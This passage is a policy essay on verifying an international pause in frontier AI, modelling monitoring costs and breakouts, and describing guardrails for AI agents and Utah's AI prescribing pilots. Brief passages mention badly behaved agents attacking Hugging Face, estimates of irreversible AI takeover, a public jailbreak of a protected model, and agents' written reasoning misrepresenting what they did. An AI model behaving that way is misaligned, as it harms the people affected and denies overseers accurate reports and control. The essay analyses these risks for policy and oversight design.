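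Inspectors can more easily check that nobody is training a new model than check how people use an existing one. Scher and colleagues' most fragile assumption, made in August 2025, was that this difficulty mattered less because existing models did not obviously seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. An agreement signed now would probably have to monitor the use of existing models as well, and Scher and colleagues don't know how hard that would be.

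### Which checks are ready?

The draft depends on methods that governments have never tried on AI. Scher and Thiergart group these methods by what they are meant to establish, and assume that the violator is a government willing to spend billions of dollars to evade them.

| What inspectors want to establish | Possible soon, with access to the site | Still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI chips are | Registers, counts by inspectors, security cameras, satellite images | Chips that securely report their own location (2–4 years) |
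| That known chips are not doing a large training run | Switching chips off; slow connections between groups of chips | Repeating logged jobs in a data centre both sides trust; a sealed processor beside each chip that records its work (2–3 years, including fitting) |
| That tests of a rival's model are genuine | Basic protected computing on existing chips | Protection that withstands a government's attack; tests that reliably measure the model |
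| Whether people are hiding a project or lying about one | Whistleblower programmes, interviews | AI inspectors that both sides trust |

Slow connections would hamper training a large model much more than using it. In a large training run, groups of chips keep exchanging corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which would take nearly half an hour over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A written answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore let chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128, but only slowly with everything else. Those chips could still answer customers but would be of little use in a large training run.

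Inspectors would have to examine the cables but not the company's code, which makes this one of the least intrusive methods. However, it would interfere with images and video, and it would stop working if developers learned to train with much less communication.

Accounting for chip time is more general but leaves little room for error. A data centre logs every job, and inspectors repeat a sample elsewhere to check that the log is accurate. At the speed Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 hours of chip time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.3 million such hours a month. If inspectors could account for 95% of them, the remaining 365,000 would still be enough for a forbidden run. Whoever repeats the jobs also needs the code and possibly the weights, so both governments would have to trust the site where the jobs are repeated. Coe and Vaynman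 found the same conflict between openness and security in arms control generally.

The waiting times in the table date from 2024. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant advance in chips that can monitor themselves, and still thought two to five more years was the most relevant estimate of the wait. Countries that wanted an agreement sooner would have to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres, or switch off any chips that nobody could check.

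### Research leaves fewer traces

Scher looked at how governments could enforce the other half of the draft, the limits on research. One analysis found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024, had required less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft requires a cluster to be in a monitored building only if it is at least twice that size, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters as small as eight H100s.

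An idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, so researchers on a secret project would eventually want more chips. If they used a monitored data centre, inspectors reviewing the training code could spot an undeclared method. Scher rates this among the most valuable checks, but it can't help if the larger data centre is also secret.

People may be easier to watch than small computing clusters. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to push the frontier forward, and that most would stop if the work became a crime. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Rewards and asylum could encourage people to report those who continue. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. But whistleblower reports can come very late,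 as they did with the Soviet germ weapons programme.

If AI systems take over the research, a secret project would need chips but hardly any of the people who might report it. Governments would meet fewer legal objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring researchers, but they could monitor only the systems running on chips they had already found.

Scher lists 28 methods, of which governments could begin with whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Automated review of a company's code is promising because it could report a violation without showing inspectors the code. The inspectors would still need proof that the review covered everything and that nobody had tricked the AI system doing it. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is uncertain how well any of these methods would work.

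### How long would monitoring be worth its price?

Monitoring can deter cheating only if governments are willing to pay for it. Gan adds this problem to the model of a leader and a follower, in response to the AI Futures Project's plan for a verified five-year pause. A country that secretly breaks the pause gains an advantage if nobody notices in time. If the other country notices within the response window, it restarts its own development, and the cheat gains no more than it would have in an open race. Better monitoring makes cheating less attractive, but neither country will pay more for it than the agreement is worth. The agreement can therefore last only if each country gains at least as much from the pause as it must pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable.

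In Gan's example, an open race is worth 1 to each country, a pause that both keep is worth 2.5, and an undetected breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats. If c is the chance of catching a breakout in time, breaking out is worth 3.2 − 2.2c, so monitoring must catch at least about 32% of breakouts to bring that down to 2.5. If the window for catching one is 12 months, a system that takes 31 months on average to discover a breakout is just good enough. Running it lowers each country's payoff by 0.86. Since the pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, each country is still 0.64 better off.

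If the time to respond is halved, the system has to work twice as fast. In the example, this doubles its cost to 1.72, more than the pause's value of 1.5. The cost and the value are equal when there are 6.89 months to respond.

The time available to detect a secret programme shrinks as the pause continues, even if everyone complies. Compute keeps growing, so a programme that starts later has more chips and needs less time to reach the level at which the leader paused.

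| Month of the pause | Months a secret follower needs to catch up | Cost of deterring it | Gain left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

Catch-up time passes 6.89 months in month 18.9, after which neither country would pay for enough monitoring. The capability gap hasn't changed by then, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the danger.

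Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start, because the countries would need a window of almost 14 months. Delay also undermines cooperation, which ends in month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart after it discovers a breakout.

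The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors verify it. This lowers the risk of catastrophe while both comply, which in the example raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. They are then less tempted to cheat, and more monitoring is worthwhile, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. They also depend on the follower's strength. With its share of compute, China would take around eight months to catch up from six months behind, and in Gan's results for followers of about that strength, cooperation ends between months 2.5 and 8. If China is only three months behind, it would catch up in about six months even if it depended heavily on the leader. That is less than the minimum of 6.89 months, so with the example's payoffs and monitoring cost,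 the agreement could not begin.

Deterrence is also a low standard. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of getting away with it. That risk might be acceptable for a breach that the other side could later reverse, but not for one that ends in superintelligence. Cutting the chance to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

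Deterrence also depends on the threat to restart, which a country will carry out only if racing is better than waiting. In the example, racing is worth 1 and waiting 0.6. Gan also tried a version in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. There, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 28%, the threat is believable from the first day, but a pause is worth so little more than a race that cooperation ends almost immediately.

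Even when monitoring is affordable, the two countries may still race. If each expects the other to break the agreement, neither gains by keeping it, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as in the simple two-player example. Inspections can give each country a reason to expect the other to comply, but the countries need some trust to begin with.

### Could the countries stop the clock?

The longer a pause lasts, the less time a secret follower needs to catch up, because new chips keep arriving. Gan doesn't work out what would happen if compute stopped growing, but the follower equation implies that a secret follower would then need about 15 months, whether it started on the first day of the pause or five years later.

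The draft by Scher and colleagues allows for something close to this. The council could limit the yearly production of AI chips to what members need to replace old ones, plus modest growth for approved uses. It would have to set the limit in computing power, because if it limited only the number of chips, owners could replace each old chip with a much faster one. The limit would also have to cover the factories China is building for itself. And research restrictions would have to work, because algorithms improving threefold a year could have nearly the same effect as the fourfold yearly growth in compute that Gan assumes.

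A shortage of new chips would do heavy harm. AI companies would struggle to serve more customers, even with their existing models. Chipmakers would lose most of their growth, which would hurt Taiwan and South Korea, two of the places whose cooperation an agreement needs most. Hospitals and scientists would have to compete for the same limited supply.

A freeze would also lock in America's large advantage in compute, and Beijing would probably see that as another way to keep China second. Letting China build up its compute first would answer that objection but leave less time to respond to a violation. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, or about five if compute is frozen. Both periods are too short at the monitoring cost assumed in the example, but the agreement could start if monitoring cost half as much.

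If China had caught up in capability too, any secret advance would immediately put whichever side cheated ahead, and cooperation would depend on how large a lead is decisive. Gan finds that, with compute still growing, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but never starts if six months is enough. The terms China is most likely to accept therefore need the best monitoring.

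Faster responses would help. Scher and colleagues suggest switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's large clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing each chip's licence. Either would require chips more secure than today's, and each government would have to accept that its rival could disable much of its AI industry.

Setting up the checks also takes time. The draft gives members 120 days to declare their chips, so a six-month pause would be two-thirds over before either country had a complete list. The countries could begin sooner, and Scher and colleagues recommend that governments start tracking chips and mapping data centres now, before any agreement exists.

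## Would the time gained make AI safer?

Monitoring on that scale would be justified only if people used the time gained. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the question "what would you do with the extra time?" had no good answer. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Slowing down to work on their alignment, he writes, felt like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now expects much more from an extra year or two because current models can do all of these things, so researchers can watch an AI system go wrong and test remedies.

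He also thinks there is little time. In September he warned that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that were more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face, and just as badly behaved, could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

People who wanted a halt earlier had an answer to his question. The 2023 open letter called on laboratories and outside experts to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety rules that independent experts would audit. It also called for new regulators. None of that required a model that could deceive anyone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives further reasons to start early. Early pacing sets a precedent and lets institutions learn how to do it. A government that plans to wait for the danger point may change its mind, or may pass that point before everyone agrees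 it has arrived. The group's members still disagree about whether to slow down sharply today.

Amodei's argument is stronger against a 2023 pause for alignment research than against a pause to build institutions. The outside evaluators he now wants inside every company could have started work in 2023.

### Two kinds of danger

Gan's model separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, which builds up with each step in capability. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

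*danger per month = (danger of models in use + danger per step × speed of progress) × e^(−S)*

Safety research at its ordinary pace adds 0.086 to S each month, or about 1.03 in a year. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, a year of research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. A second year cuts it to 13%.

A pause stops the danger from training, but people keep using the existing models, so each extra month adds some risk. The amount depends on when the pause comes. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months to reach the top of the capability scale, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger over that period adds up to 1.39, which means a 75% chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−1.39)). The table applies Gan's formulas to a one-year pause with ordinary safety research and no growth in compute.

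| | Danger before the pause | During it | After it | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No pause** | – | – | – | 1.39 | 75% |
| **Pause at the start** | 0 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 40% |
| **Pause halfway up the capability scale** | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.12 | 67% |

The later pause helps much less, mainly because the models in use by then are far more dangerous. AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view and cares most about slowing down late, when the risk of going too fast is higher and smarter AI systems can help with alignment.

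The disagreement comes largely from Gan's assumption that a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge whether the models are weak or strong, which Amodei denies. For the halfway pause to do as well as the early one, research would have to be about four times as fast by the halfway point. Taking the most dangerous models out of service during the pause would also help.

### Where the 75% and 40% come from

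Both figures are judgments by AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard alignment will be. The 75% is the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed. The group thought the United States could reduce that chance to 40% while staying ahead of China, if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. The cap would be about 1% per company per month, which the group calls enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

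Gan then assigned the 40% to a one-year pause and chose the strength of safety research to match. The 36% in the worked example therefore follows from the group's guess, and nobody has measured it.

Gan treats 75% as the top of a range and also tries 25%. If safety research worked equally well, the early pause would cut the 25% to about 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, think disaster is almost certain. By contrast, Semafor reported that supporters of faster development dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept the evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but find its consequences less clear. If automation speeds up progress only modestly, companies will have more time for safety work without a pause, and 75% is probably too high.

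### Can safety researchers use the time?

A halt doesn't make anyone do safety research. In Gan's scenario, two countries racing at full speed face an 80% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader lowers that to 29% if the compute it frees goes into safety research, but only to 71% if the leader uses all its compute to serve customers.

AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to spend a share of their compute on safety, eventually perhaps 25%. A regulator would struggle to enforce this, because most research improves both safety and capabilities. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results from that share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The share would start at about 5%, low enough that companies could misuse all of it without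 doing much harm.

In Gan's model, raising safety research's share of compute from 5% to 25% makes researchers learn only about 1.6 times as fast, because half of what they learn needs no dedicated compute and extra compute has diminishing returns for the other half. Gan assumes these proportions.

Some of the most ambitious safety research also has a long way to go. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes two examples. In one, researchers try to prove mathematically that a system can't produce harmful output, a goal many developers treat as out of reach. In the other, interpretability, researchers try to list all the concepts a model uses so that they can explain its answers, but they haven't agreed on a precise test of success.

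A year might therefore produce better safeguards without producing any proof that a stronger model is safe.

### What builds up during a pause

Critics object that progress would build up during a pause and then arrive all at once. Gan's own model includes some of this effect, often called an overhang. Because compute keeps growing during a pause, the 18-month climb takes only about 11 months after a one-year pause, 3.6 months after a three-year pause, and about one month after a five-year pause.

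Tom Davidson makes the objection in more detail in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A is AI Futures Project's proposal for a long slowdown agreed between the United States and China. It would hold back software from about 2030 but let compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

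Algorithmic ideas would also accumulate. Plan A lets companies research new algorithms but makes them publish the results, and an international body decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could immediately use all the banned ones, and more countries would have the chips to do so.

How much this matters depends on the danger without a pause. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. But if the risk without a pause is 10%, because a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion, a pause that removed the shortage could raise the risk dramatically.

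In Gan's scenario, longer joint pauses are safer despite the faster restart. The chance of catastrophe is 27% after a one-year pause, 7% after two years and 2.3% after three. These figures are only weakly reassuring, because Gan counts the danger of each step in capability but not how fast the steps come. A company that goes through every step in a month may not have time to notice a problem, let alone fix it. The result also depends on Gan's assumption that the winner ends the danger from its rival. If both continue to the highest level of capability, the risk after a two-year pause is 79%.

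The objection is strongest against a pause that freezes models while chips and algorithmic advances accumulate, and then ends suddenly. It is much weaker if the agreement also limits chip production and research, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would, or if governments raise the limits gradually. Fewer chips and algorithmic advances would also accumulate during a short pause by one country.

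AI Futures Project recognises the problem and proposes to address it through deterrence. Under Plan A, America would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival could quickly seize or destroy them if the deal broke down. Davidson doubts that either government would carry out this threat, because each would lose its own data centres too, along with most of the factories and robots that depended on them, and the country that broke the deal might already have copied its best model elsewhere.

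Davidson would rather begin by freezing hardware and letting software improve slowly. One drawback is that developers with less compute might have to rely on smaller models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read, instead of large models that could reason in readable text. Another is that new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but a government that starts by limiting chips can build more later, whereas it would find it very hard to destroy chips it had already built. I find that argument persuasive, at least for the first years of an agreement.

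### What waiting would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and advanced AI might eventually save many of them. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, makes this point himself. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the fullest recent attempt to weigh this potential benefit against the danger, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today.

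In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it now raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Few people would give up 40 years of life for a 3% chance of 1,400, and Bostrom's later versions of the model allow for this by valuing extra years less as a life gets longer. The simple model also compares launching now with never launching, whereas a pause only postpones the launch.

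The comparison is much more favourable to waiting if the delay is only one year. Bostrom's figure of 40 years implies that about 2.5% of people die in a year. If a year of safety research cut the risk to 36% of its starting level, as in Gan's scenario, waiting would raise life expectancy whenever the starting risk was above about 4%. Waiting would clearly be better at a starting risk of 75%, but it would lower life expectancy at 2%.

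Bostrom finds that when the starting risk is low, it is best to launch at once unless safety research is exceptionally fast. Higher risks justify waiting, but usually for less than ten years. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers have the finished system to study, then fairly fast for about a year, with diminishing returns after that. He therefore often favours moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing briefly before deploying it widely.

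This is close to Amodei's reason for preferring a pause now to one in 2023. But it requires a developer to stop at the right moment, after a race that has rewarded everyone for continuing. Internal use could also be dangerous before any wide deployment. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in the present circumstances. A note with the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concedes that it leaves out other important factors, including how to minimise the risk of extinction. That omission matters because, if people not yet born count too, extinction is a far greater loss than a year's delay. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays could be worthwhile. However, Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment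 risk* (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder added that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk.

A delay would also harm people who are old or seriously ill more than the young and healthy. Doctors and scientists could still use existing models during a halt, so the 62 million deaths are an upper limit on the number a year's delay could cause. The economic cost is harder to estimate. In AI Futures Project's simplest version of a pause, companies would put all their compute into serving customers, so they would keep their current business but lose the growth that better models would have brought.

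### When should a pause end?

Past treaties offer little help in deciding when a halt should end. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. Their exit terms mostly cover how a country may leave, and none sets a test for when the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end.

Every test for when to end a halt on AI has a serious weakness. A fixed date is easy to check but has nothing to do with safety, and companies could spend the last months preparing to resume development at full speed. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident, and the good behaviour of today's models is poor evidence about stronger ones. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments might not accept its verdict.

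A technical test can be misleading, even though it sounds more objective. Finke describes one in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.

Finke recommends limiting the halt to five years at first. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for resuming development, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as an outsider getting close to the frontier. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest recent frontier data centre took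 to build.

The weak point is that the governments may disagree. Extending the halt also requires their agreement, so a country that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out. The 2025 statement on superintelligence has the opposite problem, because a determined minority might indefinitely block the scientific consensus or public support it requires for lifting its prohibition.

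AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a slower path on which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and stop new training runs while they negotiate the rules. Development then resumes slowly, with companies publishing their algorithms but not their model weights. In 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, the two countries pause development until 2040.

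*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* considers a complete and lasting halt but expects any treaty to fail eventually, as the START nuclear treaties did after about 30 years. It prefers that development resume earlier under good conditions than later in a chaotic race. It also warns that a longer halt could give a secret project more time to succeed. It would favor a full halt if the deal looked stable and more capable AI did little to help with safety.

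Plan A places the long pause late, so researchers would have expert-level systems to study and work with. In Gan's model, models in use are also most dangerous then, so the plan depends on safety research going much faster by that point. It also depends on the deal holding for five years while compute grows, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example.

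## What do guardrails on AI agents consist of?

A firm can put guardrails on an AI agent without waiting for a treaty. Most guardrails adapt controls that companies already use for employees who spend company money, such as spending limits, countersignatures and audits. One of the fullest official descriptions is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which revised the framework in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

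IMDA distinguishes between what an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, and how much it decides for itself. An agent that can read every file in a company but change none may be fairly safe to run unsupervised, while one that can only make payments is riskier.

Suppose a firm of 200 people uses an agent to buy its supplies. Employees ask for printer toner or light bulbs, and the agent compares suppliers, places the order and pays. It makes up to 20 purchases an hour.

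### Setting up the agent

The firm's IT staff give the agent its own **identity**, so that the accounts show which orders it placed. The firm also makes a person, here the office manager, responsible for what the agent does. IMDA recommends an identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. It also recommends a central register of all the firm's agents, which makes it harder to forget one that is still running. But most login systems are designed for a single user and work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different rights or starts other agents.

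The office manager and the IT staff then set **permissions** that cover only what the task requires. The agent can search the catalogues of approved suppliers and spend up to $500 at a time, but it can't open payroll files or add a supplier. As a general rule, an agent shouldn't have any right that the person instructing it lacks.

These limits are more reliable when they don't depend on the model following instructions. A payment card that declines amounts over $500 works even if the model ignores a written instruction not to exceed that sum. IMDA prefers such hard limits wherever the firm can state the rule in advance. In one of its case studies, Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, has an agent that runs the payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation with a maximum total, and secure hardware blocks any action outside it. The hardware also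 holds the salaries and bank details, so the agent never receives them.

**Human approval** is for acts that are costly or hard to reverse. If the office manager spent three minutes on every order, 20 orders would take an hour, and there would be little point in having the agent. So the agent needs the manager's approval only for purchases above $500, new contracts and anything odd, such as a price twice the usual one.

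Dayos, a business software company, similarly sorted its IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its AI agent handles about 60% of requests alone, mostly simple ones such as password resets, and a reviewer examines a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

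People who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. IMDA therefore suggests tracking how often approvers refuse and how quickly they decide. An office manager who has approved 400 orders in a row, at four seconds each, provides little protection.

Before the agent spends real money, the firm **tests** it on practice orders. It checks whether the agent buys the right item in the right quantity, whether it sends a $600 order to the manager, and what it does when a supplier has run out. The firm needs to repeat these tests when the developer updates the model, because a small change can alter how the whole system behaves. Since test results are an unreliable guide to real use, IMDA also recommends introducing agents gradually and watching them closely.

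### When an order goes wrong

Suppose an update makes the agent overlook orders it has already placed, and it starts buying toner every three minutes. If nobody notices for three hours, the most it can spend is

*20 purchases an hour × 3 hours × $500 = $30,000*

The formula helps the firm decide what to improve. An alert that suspends the agent after five identical orders would cut the maximum loss from this fault to $2,500. A daily limit of $4,000 would cap the spending even if nobody noticed the fault. It would also cover a weakness in the $500 rule, which lets an order for ten $400 chairs go through as ten separate purchases.

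To find out what happened, the office manager checks the **activity records**, which should show each request, what the agent looked up, what it ordered and who approved it. The IT staff should keep these records where the agent can't change them. The agent's own written reasoning is weaker evidence, because it may not accurately explain what the agent did.

The manager also needs a way to **stop the agent and undo its work**. Cancelling the card and the login is more reliable than messaging the agent to stop. Undoing the work takes longer, because someone has to cancel orders and send back toner. If suppliers refund 80% of the money, the loss falls from $30,000 to $6,000, plus the cost of returns. Meanwhile, someone at the firm who still knows how to do the buying by hand has to take over.

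**Incident reporting** matters most to people outside the firm. The office manager tells the agent's supplier, which can withdraw the update and warn its other customers. A regulator that collected such reports could spot a fault that each firm had taken for an isolated mistake.

**Liability** determines who pays for the toner if it can't be returned. Usually the buyer pays first. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software acting for a firm can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed the order. The firm might recover some of the money from the agent's supplier, but the model, the software around it and the purchasing tools may come from three different companies. IMDA advises firms to settle each party's obligations by contract beforehand.

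**Insurance** can spread the remaining losses. If a firm had a 2% chance each year of losing the full $30,000, its expected annual loss would be $600. Detecting faults in one hour instead of three would reduce that to $200, and an insurer that lowered its premium accordingly would give the firm a reason to install better alerts. The 2% is hypothetical, and insurers have little experience to estimate the real figure from.

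### What the $30,000 limit leaves out

The calculation covers money that one agent spends through one card, but not what the agent commits the firm to spend later. A subscription at $400 a month with a three-year minimum passes the $500 check and costs $14,400. If the agent signed up for sixty of them in three hours, they would cost $864,000. The manager is supposed to approve new contracts, but that works only if the system classifies a subscription as a contract.

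The agent could cause some of the worst harms while spending almost nothing. It might email a supplier a list of employees' home addresses, which the firm can't get back, or save money by buying smoke alarms that don't work. A spending limit wouldn't prevent either, so the firm would need separate controls on what the agent can send and which products it can choose.

Other harms fall on people outside the firm. An agent might consistently pass over small suppliers for no good reason. Sellers' pricing agents might watch one another and settle on higher prices without anyone telling them to collude, a possibility researchers have already studied in older pricing software. Every buyer would then pay too much, even though each purchase stayed within its limit.

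If the faulty update reached 10,000 firms with the same limits, they could together lose $300 million in the same three hours, even though the limits worked at every firm. Only the agent's supplier could prevent that, for example by sending the update to 100 firms first.

The limit also applies only to purchases made with the card. It would not restrict an agent that got into another system, or anything a model does during training.

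IMDA accepts that some risk always remains and tells each organisation to decide whether that risk is tolerable. That is sensible advice for losses the organisation bears itself. But an organisation has much less reason to count losses that fall on others, unless the law makes it pay for them.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A firm can also start with strict oversight and relax it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. It can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

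For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. But in the company's own account, reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians approve each of the early prescriptions, and the final reviews cover a 10% sample every month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a person.

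To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, so sampling can't begin before 28 December.

Meeting these thresholds would be limited evidence of safety. If a treatment seriously harmed 3% of patients, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no such harm in the first 100. After 500 patients without a serious event, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. That uncertainty is acceptable for acne creams, which doctors have used for decades, but the same result would be weak evidence for a system whose rare mistakes could kill someone. If the system only just met the 95% target, about 25 of 500 patients in the second stage would get a prescription the physician disagreed with, and the physician would find out only afterwards.

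An earlier Utah pilot shows why it helps to check an AI system's performance before relaxing oversight. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. In January, the company claimed that the system matched human clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, Fortune reported. In the pilot's first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctors also disagree with one another, and at least one of two physicians thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. But a 91% agreement rate would miss Nolla's target, and Doctronic's doctors were still checking the system's work.

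Utah sets stricter requirements for riskier medicines. Legion Health's system renews some psychiatric prescriptions. Its decisions must match physicians' judgment in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which physicians check before the prescription is renewed, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Legion must also send the state monthly reports that include complaints and any harm to patients.

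Not all doctors welcomed these arrangements. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended immediately suspending Doctronic's pilot, complaining that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. Nolla worked with the board before launching.

Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI. It is unclear how well these protections would work. Michelle Mello of Stanford said courts had not worked out who is liable, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Mello also warned that people who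 approve one limited use of medical AI soon end up with many more.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device under federal law, in which case it might need federal approval.

### What governments require

Few official rules deal specifically with agents. Singapore has a framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards, and China's government published *Implementation Opinions* on agents in May 2026. The European Union's *AI Act* and California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* are broader laws that cover some agents or the models behind them.

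| | Binding? | Who is covered | Developer's internal use | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Singapore's framework** | No | Organisations that deploy agents in Singapore | No special rules | None of its own |
| **NIST's standards work** | No | Anyone who chooses to follow it | No special rules | None |
| **EU *AI Act*** | Yes | Providers and business users of AI systems, mainly for high-risk uses; developers of general-purpose models | Largely exempt if purely internal | For most breaches, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
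| **California's frontier AI law** | Yes | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **China's *Implementation Opinions*** | Partly; a policy for regulators to carry out | Developers, platforms and service providers, with stricter rules in sensitive sectors | No special rules | Product recalls in sensitive sectors; no fines set |

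Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A firm that ignored the framework and lost a customer's money could still face a claim under ordinary law.

**NIST** is at an earlier stage. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 and asked for comments on agent security and on how to identify and authorise agents, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reported that NIST's AI centre also planned sessions with people from finance, health care and education. NIST can't fine anyone, but voluntary standards can gain some force when customers write them into contracts or courts use them to judge whether a firm was careful.

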